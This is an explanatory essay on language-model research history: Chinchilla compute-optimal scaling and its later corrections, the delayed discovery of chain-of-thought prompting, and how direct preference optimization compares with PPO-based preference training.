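| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
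|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### Three estimates of the best split

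*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind study that produced Chinchilla, reopened the question of how to split compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

DeepMind's researchers first trained models of various sizes, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted the size of the model with the lowest loss. The best numbers of parameters and training tokens both grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.50.

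The second estimate used nine fixed compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, with models of many sizes trained at each. At a given budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little text. The sizes with the lowest loss at the nine budgets implied that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.51.

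The third method fits one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second and third terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited training text, respectively. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

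The best split follows from the formula. Adding 1% to the parameters shrinks the second term by about α percent, but at fixed compute it also removes 1% of the tokens, which raises the third term by about β percent. The split is right when the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Given this and compute = 6*ND*, the best *N* grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues report exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

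All three results are close to an equal division, in which quadrupling the compute doubles both the parameters and the tokens. The ratio then stays at about 20 tokens per parameter. The second method gave parameter exponents of 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, so the result did not depend on one dataset.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training a large model, Chinchilla. They estimated that DeepMind had used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train Gopher, and their estimates of the best model size for that much compute ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion for Chinchilla. The simple rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the two budgets match only approximately.

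| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts, after five examples) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that score 15 months early. But Gopher had already beaten their forecast for June 2022, so the new split between model size and training data explains only part of why scores rose faster than predicted.

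Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text than Gopher, and DeepMind had only this one pair of large models to compare. Still, the gains are too broad for those differences to explain easily. Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter of the compute for each token it processes or writes, because it has a quarter of the parameters, and test scores don't reflect this advantage.

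### What GPT-3's compute could have bought

GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*². Setting this equal to GPT-3's budget gives about 51 billion parameters and 1.02 trillion tokens. The published formula gives these losses:

| | GPT-3 as trained | Same compute at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
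| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Loss, including E = 1.69 | 2.002 | 1.961 |

By the Chinchilla paper's loss formula, limited training text added four times as much to GPT-3's loss as limited model size did, so too much of the compute had gone into size. A better split of the same compute would have lowered the loss by only 0.041. But a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would match GPT-3's loss using 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while GPT-3 used about 2.6 times as much.

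That figure is probably too high, because the published formula has a flaw. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again. They found that the published values did not fit the data well. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed. The stated precision of the result was another sign of a problem, because achieving it would have required some 600,000 training runs.

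The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The published values implied that about 70 tokens per parameter would be best at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind used 20 and its other two methods supported 20. The corrected values also give about 20, which resolves the inconsistency. With these values, GPT-3's predicted loss is 2.009 as trained and 1.992 after reallocation, which reduces the estimated compute saving to a factor of about 1.6. Both this estimate and the earlier one are approximate, because they apply a formula fitted to DeepMind's models and text to another company's model.

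The basic finding is more secure than the exact ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the data are compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) replaces the sum of separate penalties for model size and data with a formula that links the two. The new formula predicts the losses of unseen runs more accurately in most of the paper's tests.

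### Why developers now use far more text

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. This ratio leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. A company with many users can therefore save money by training a smaller model on more tokens.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives an example of two models with the same loss. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 276 billion tokens, and the other has 5.4 billion parameters and was trained on 367 billion. The smaller model takes 3 × 10²⁰ more FLOP to train but 3.2 billion fewer FLOP for each token it processes in use, so its total compute is lower after about 94 billion tokens. The saving is 2.6% of total compute after 200 billion tokens of use and would be 21% after 10 trillion.

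Developers have since trained models on far more tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 base models. Among models that use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models under 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, the median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models anyone can download.

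Meta's Llama 3 8B shows how much extra training compute a developer may use to get a smaller model. According to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a model with 33 billion parameters could reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but would take about four times as much compute to run. These estimates are rough because Llama's ratio of tokens to parameters lies far outside the fitted data. They still suggest that Llama 3 8B is further from the training optimum than GPT-3 was, though in the opposite direction, because Meta deliberately trained a small model on more data.

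*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that the case for small models is stronger when a model answers the same question many times, because each extra attempt adds to the cost of using it. Chinchilla's lasting effect was to show developers how much more a small model could learn, though few still train at its ratio.

### Where the first rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier error to the way Kaplan and colleagues measured short training runs. Training usually starts with large adjustments to the parameters and ends with small ones. Kaplan and colleagues planned this decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens, then used the loss partway through as the result for a shorter run. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss, so short runs looked worse than they should have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)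 still gives a version of this explanation, attributing the error to the early stages of unfinished runs.

It turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the method one step at a time. They started from the power of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured directly. The better-known 0.73 includes a later adjustment for batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters.

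| Step | Power of compute for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decline in adjustments to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without a decline | 0.50 |

The largest step corrects a counting error. A model's last layer turns its internal result into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their parameter counts, along with the table that turns tokens into numbers at the start. They did so because the loss then followed a cleaner curve. The omission removes 94% of the parameters in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, but only 8% in the largest. Small models therefore looked much smaller than they were, and the best model size appeared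 to grow faster with compute than it did.

The next error was in the warmup, an opening phase in which the adjustments start small and gradually grow. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup, about 1.6 billion tokens. Some of the small models should ideally have finished training before then, so they needed extra text just to get past the warmup. This exaggerated how much data small models needed and hid how much more the larger ones needed. Small models also received too few adjustments, because their batches were as large as those for big models.

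Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run, but this fix moved the power only from 0.60 to 0.57. The last experiment reached 0.50 with no decline at all, so DeepMind had misidentified the mistake in the old rule, although its own rule was right.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, identified the counting error almost entirely by algebra. They took the Chinchilla loss formula, removed the parameters that the 2020 work had not counted, and simulated models of the sizes used in that work. The best model size then appeared to grow as compute to the power 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which fitted values they used. As a check, they trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. Counting every parameter gave a power of 0.49, and leaving out the same ones as in 2020 gave 0.74.

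### Whether the error was expensive to find

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggested that the correction took until 2022 because finding the error required many very large training runs and because the error did little harm until models became huge.

The DeepMind study was expensive. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) estimates that its experiments used about 5.59 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as training Gopher took. A different training schedule could have cut that by more than half.

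The correction did not require expensive runs. Porian and colleagues used 3.03 × 10²¹ FLOP for their whole project, about 1% of GPT-3's compute. That took 22,300 chip-hours, which would cost $33,000 to $67,000 at rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The final experiment and its tuning used about a tenth of that compute. They predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget from runs of at most 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and came within 15% of the size DeepMind chose. Chinchilla's budget was about 23,000 times larger than their largest run. None of their models was larger than the biggest that Kaplan and colleagues had trained in 2020.

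Porian and colleagues already knew the answer they were looking for. A researcher in 2020 who fixed the counting error would have seen the power fall to about 0.7 and might have stopped there, with no reason to suspect two more mistakes. All three mistakes matter less in large runs, because the last layer is a small share of the model, a fixed warmup is a small share of the training, and the optimizer settings have less effect. DeepMind could pay for large runs, so its result did not depend on finding every flaw in the small experiments.

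There were also reasons to doubt the result at the time. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that Hestness and colleagues had found the reverse in 2017, that data should grow faster than model size. They also showed that their formulas would contradict each other at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because the training data would grow too slowly to support the predicted loss. They thought this might mark the limit of what such models could learn from text. Training GPT-3 took over a third of that compute the same year, and training MT-NLG later took almost exactly that amount.

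Byrnes's other reason is stronger. DeepMind compared the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP by training one model of 4.7 billion parameters and one of 2.8 billion, and the smaller model performed better. The two runs would cost between $2,400 and $11,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. But by the corrected formula, the difference in loss is only about 0.009, equivalent to 11% of the compute. By the same formula, GPT-3 used 1.6 times as much compute as its loss required, Gopher 2.0 times and MT-NLG 2.9 times. A small laboratory therefore had little to gain from a better rule, while the potential gain for the largest developers grew with each new model.

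Even so, a saving of almost 40% on GPT-3's training run would have paid for the necessary experiments many times over. Developers kept training oversized models after GPT-3, which is fairly good evidence that they didn't know about the error. They also weren't searching independently, since they trusted the same paper and copied the same figure of 300 billion training tokens. Adding competitors does little to speed up a discovery when they all rely on the same assumption.

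The case therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that well-funded researchers can miss an affordable improvement, but it is a mild example. They missed it for at most about two years, and even for MT-NLG the corrected formula gives a 2.9-fold gain, less than the fourfold gain Christiano said would surprise him.

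## Chain-of-thought prompting and whether it could have been found earlier

DeepMind had to train new models to show that its split of the budget was better. Chain-of-thought prompting works on an existing model and changes only the prompt, the text a user gives the model. The prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. This raised the score of Google's largest model of 2022 on a school mathematics test from 18% to 57%.

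Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the technique with a word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Their prompt gives a solved example about tennis balls, then asks how many apples the cafeteria has. When the example gives only its answer, 11, the model also gives only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the example shows its working (two cans of three balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model writes out its own working, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the correct answer.

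### Why written steps help

A model does the same series of calculations for every token it writes, however hard the problem is. If it writes the answer first, it has to solve the whole problem in the calculations before the answer. Writing fifty tokens of working first gives a model of GPT-3's size another 17.5 trillion operations, at 2 operations per parameter per token.

The steps also store partial results. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, points out that a model like GPT-3 has no internal state it carries forward and updates, so its own output has to serve as working memory. Once the model has written that 3 apples remain, it only has to read the 3 and add 6. Easier steps matter because errors multiply. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time solves 59% of problems, while one that manages 99% per step solves 95%. Gwern suspects that models didn't show their working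 unprompted because people rarely do so in the text the models learned from.

Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by testing the largest version of Google's LaMDA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. LaMDA solved 6.5% of them when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out the steps first. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, so extra tokens alone did not help, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. The content of the steps clearly matters, although the test with dots is a little unfair, because the row was only as long as the equation for the problem and nothing in training had taught the model to calculate while writing dots.

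### Large models gained and small ones did not

The team wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all of its arithmetic tests. Wei and colleagues report these scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | With worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, later versions | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
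| GPT-3, later versions | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The previous best score, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained on worked solutions, used alongside a second model that picked the most promising of many attempts. PaLM beat that score with only eight examples in its prompt.

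Small models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense, and even medium-sized ones made mistakes that larger ones avoided. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces a person can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8. Wei and colleagues wrote that chain-of-thought prompting starts to work at around 100 billion parameters, but size isn't the only factor, since their own table shows the 62-billion PaLM tripling its score while a slightly larger LaMDA barely improved.

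The gain also depends on the problem. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on single-step arithmetic problems with or without chain-of-thought prompting, and the largest GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on one set of common-sense questions when prompted this way.

Where the technique works, the gain is large. With worked steps, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM easily beat a model almost nine times its size that answered directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate a compute-equivalent gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. The technique needs no extra training compute, but each answer takes about ten times as much compute to produce. Even so, the estimated gain is well above the factor of four that Christiano had said would soon surprise him.

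### Five words and a majority vote

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples, an approach known as zero-shot prompting. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final number. With a later version of GPT-3, the five words raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

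The exact wording of the prompt mattered less than whether it encouraged the model to reason. On MultiArith, accuracy was 77.3% with the single word "First," and 57.5% with "Let's think". It fell to 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. Eight worked examples still did best, at 93.0%.

Xuezhi Wang and five other members of the Google team behind the worked examples had meanwhile improved the results from written steps with a method called self-consistency. The model solves the same problem many times with some randomness, and the method takes the most common final answer. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the correct one can win even when most attempts fail. For example, if the correct answer is 9, and four attempts out of ten give 9 while the other six give six different numbers, the method picks 9. Self-consistency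 raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.9% to 74.4%, though the computation required grows with the number of attempts.

### What such prompts add now

Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so chain-of-thought prompting adds less. In November 2026, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues measured how much less in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They compared chain-of-thought prompting with two kinds of direct answer. For one, they asked the model for only the answer. For the other, they wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

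The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model they ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by only 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points over forcing it to give only the answer. This is because Qwen4-Max wrote long replies to 79% of the questions even when they asked for just the answer. Such a model still benefits from written reasoning, but it mostly doesn't need the instruction to reason. Three leading developers no longer let users turn off reasoning in their flagship models.

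Small models have changed even more. Of the models in the 2022 tests known to have fewer than 35 billion parameters, only one gained anything on GSM8K, and it gained 0.3 points. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 openly available models of up to 35 billion parameters, and the one-third that benefited most gained about 69 points on the same test. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, though, the median gain was only 0.7 points. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the falling size requirement partly to training models on chains of thought.

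Asking a model to reason step by step can even hurt its performance if it already does so. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites an experiment in which such prompts lowered reasoning models' scores on a range of cognitive psychology tasks. Models without built-in reasoning also lost accuracy, but less. The guide still recommends telling a model to "think hard", because some models vary how long they reason. In its example, ChatGPT miscounted a set of references after less than five seconds of reasoning and counted them correctly after about 400 seconds. This is weak evidence for the advice, since there was only one trial of each.

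### People had the idea several times

In 2017, Ling and colleagues trained a model from scratch to solve mathematics problems by writing out the steps in ordinary language. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work by training GPT-3 on a larger set of worked solutions they had collected. Later that year, Nye and colleagues taught models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", which let them add numbers of up to ten digits and work out what short programs would do. The group also tried giving a few examples in the prompt, but Kojima and colleagues note that this worked less well than training. These researchers mostly treated step-by-step reasoning as a skill that a model had to learn from a large set of solutions.

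Gwern credits hobbyists who were early users of GPT-3 with discovering chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020. Some of them accessed the model through AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game. GPT-3 failed at most multiplication problems when a player asked only for the result, but it could often succeed when the player set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. According to Gwern, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed this widely, and the research group EleutherAI and several academic teams later rediscovered it. Gwern took part in those discussions and gives no test scores, so the account is better evidence for the date than for the size of the effect.

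A February 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell is firmer evidence. They showed the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" working on a simple arithmetic problem, but did not measure it on a benchmark. Kojima and colleagues did so the following year with a newer model, and the prompt scored 72.2% on MultiArith, close to the score of their own best phrase.

### Access, attention or model size

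OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, and Wei and colleagues posted the first version of their chain-of-thought paper twenty months later, on 28 January 2022. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months and treats the case as a warning about AI risk, because a model already in public use turned out to be much more capable than people had thought.

Model size explains why nobody had found chain-of-thought prompting before GPT-3. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. When Wei and colleagues had a model with 1.3 billion parameters write out its steps, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 2.4% to 0.5%. A researcher who tried the idea in 2019 would have had good reason to drop it.

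Model size explains much less of the twenty months after that. The first version of the paper reports that chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the largest LaMDA's score on GSM8K and raised its score on MultiArith from 7.6% to about 45%, and that the original GPT-3 did about as well. MultiArith dates from 2015, so a researcher could have shown a sixfold improvement on an existing test in the summer of 2020. But the idea became more valuable during the delay. The version of GPT-3 that reached 46.9% on GSM8K was trained partly on data collected up to June 2021. With prompting alone, the original would have scored well below the 33% that OpenAI got by training it on worked solutions, so someone at OpenAI who tried both methods in 2021 could reasonably have preferred training.

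Access was a smaller obstacle. OpenAI controlled who could use GPT-3 directly, which kept some academics out, but players of a game had enough access to find the trick, and Google had a model of similar size by 2021. The experiment was also cheap. A prompt with eight worked examples, plus the model's answer, comes to roughly 1,000 tokens, so running a thousand questions on a model of GPT-3's size takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That would cost between 40 cents and $2 at the prices Denain and Wu assume, if the chips ran as efficiently as they do in training.

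The remaining explanation is that researchers overlooked the idea. Success didn't depend on lucky wording, since three members of the Google team each wrote their own worked steps and all three versions more than doubled LaMDA's score on GSM8K. But researchers were used to prompting models with pairs of questions and short answers, and they took the low scores as a measure of what the models could do. The habit was so strong that Wei and colleagues did not report how their models did without examples, and it was Kojima and colleagues who found the five-word version, "Let's think step by step."

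Christiano's view fits the discovery, which took about two months once a suitable model existed. But amateurs made it, and as far as the public record shows, the organisations with research budgets took another year and a half to measure it. Poor incentives explain only part of that delay. The players who found it gained nothing by running benchmarks, but a researcher could have earned a lot of credit for a few dollars of computing. The delay looks more like a failure to notice, of the kind Yudkowsky described in November 2021, two months before the paper appeared. He guessed that GPT-3 had abilities nobody had learned to use. He was thinking of translation, but GPT-3 did have such an ability in arithmetic.

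## Direct preference optimization and other simplifications of preference training

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves the model unchanged, but developers also train models to give answers that people prefer. Until 2023, they usually did this with an elaborate procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces most of that procedure with one formula. The mathematics behind it had been in print for years, which suggests that the idea was overlooked, but whether it was depends on how much the formula helped and when people began to need it.

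### The original procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that is higher for answers people are more likely to prefer.

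In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model towards higher scores. PPO uses a value model to estimate the final score of an unfinished answer. It makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below. PPO also uses clipping to limit how far one update can move the model.

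The procedure also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people ranked, so a model trained purely for high scores can start to produce odd text that scores well. To prevent this, the training program subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model.

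Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. The final training of the largest model took about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

### Why it was hard to run

| Part | What it does | What it cost for the largest InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
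| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Human rankings, and a training run of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by Davidson and colleagues' estimate |
| Value model | Estimates the score of an unfinished answer | Another 6-billion-parameter network to train alongside the main one |
| Reference model | Limits drift | A second 175-billion-parameter model to run on every answer |
| PPO | Adjusts the main model | New answers throughout training, and many settings to tune |

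PPO can require four models in memory at once (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024, *Back to Basics*). It is also slow. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), generating new answers took more than 95% of the training time, and one run on a 13-billion-parameter model lasted 60 hours. Generating answers in larger batches cut this to 12 hours, but the model's average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

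PPO's settings caused more trouble than its computing needs. Ivison and colleagues compared their program with four other public versions of PPO on eight details, such as how to rescale rewards, and found that no two made all the same choices. Such details can decide whether PPO works at all. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from a 34-billion-parameter model that solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. Basic PPO reduced this to 18.0%. With three changes (rescaling the learning signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model), PPO instead raised it to 44.4%. A team that tried only the basic version could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning made models worse.

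### From a reward to a single formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as PPO. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model, and r(x, y) the reward. The goal is to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

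The second term is the penalty for drifting, and β sets its strength. PPO searches for the best model by trial and error, but algebra gives the solution directly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. For example, if the reference model gives two answers the same probability and one has a reward higher by β, π* writes that answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. Substituting the formula into the goal confirms that π* is the best, because any other model falls short by β times a measure of its distance from π*, which is zero only when the two models match.

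Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is hard to compute because it requires summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers.

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of how people choose between two options. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer *y_w* to answer *y_l* as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x) because both answers respond to the same prompt, so this term cancels.

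What remains is the probability of a human choice, written entirely in terms of the model in training and the reference model. Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible by minimising

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Suppose β is 0.1, the log-ratio of the preferred answer is +2 and that of the rejected answer is −1. The model now gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, so the model has made some progress on this pair.

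Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO needs no separate reward model or value model, and the model being trained doesn't have to generate answers during training. Code that trains a model to imitate text needs little change beyond the loss function.

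### The first experiments and adoption

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, they trained a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using an automatic classifier to generate the preferences. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO for the same amount of drift, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly.

The 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 chose its summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time after DPO and 57% after PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither version had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

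The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The team started from a base model with 2.8 billion parameters and could not get a public PPO-trained model to beat it, so they instead compared DPO with using a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers. DPO did about as well as this method, which needs much more computation. The public model's failure suggests that PPO was hard to run well, not that it was a poor method.

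Developers of openly available models soon adopted DPO. Ivison and colleagues name Zephyr, TÜLU 2 and Mixtral-Instruct as early examples, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. *Zephyr* (2023) gives an example of how the training changes a model's tone. Before DPO, the model answered a user's request for a roast by mocking their taste in music and bad jokes. Afterward, it offered constructive criticism, which was more polite but not what the user had requested.

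### DPO against well-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues noticed that DPO was leading on academic tests while ChatGPT and Claude, the most successful products, relied on PPO. After they tuned PPO, it beat DPO in every comparison they ran. On one set of dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. The model solved 15.2% of competitive programming problems before preference training and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO, it wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none.

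An example in their paper shows how DPO can fail. Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and people have preferred the first to the second but haven't judged the third. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, however the model divides the remaining probability. A model that gives 10% to the first answer and 90% to the third achieves this minimum. PPO's penalty rules this out, because the reference model gives the third answer a probability of zero.

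Real models can have a milder form of the same problem when the comparisons involve answers unlike their own. In a safety test, Xu and colleagues found that 55.4% of a model's answers were safe after DPO, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Training the model beforehand on safe answers from the same dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers reached 99.9%, though the answers were less helpful than PPO's. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels the main barrier to replacing PPO on large, noisy datasets.

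Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and PPO on five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across a broad set of tests. It led by 2.9 points in coding but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. Average scores after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, compared with 56.8 before any preference training. A small team could therefore gain more by finding better preference data than by getting PPO to work.

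### Simpler reinforcement learning

Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere asked whether PPO needed all its parts. Its designers built it for programs that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin the training. Ahmadian's team expected less danger with a pretrained language model, because it already writes sensible text. In their experiments, clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model, affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it did no harm.

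Researchers went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats a whole answer as a single action and makes it more or less probable according to its reward. A 2019 extension, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), has the model write several answers to each prompt and replaces the value model by comparing each answer's reward with the average of the others. If four answers earn rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best answer scores 3 − 1 = +2 and the worst scores 0 − 2 = −2.

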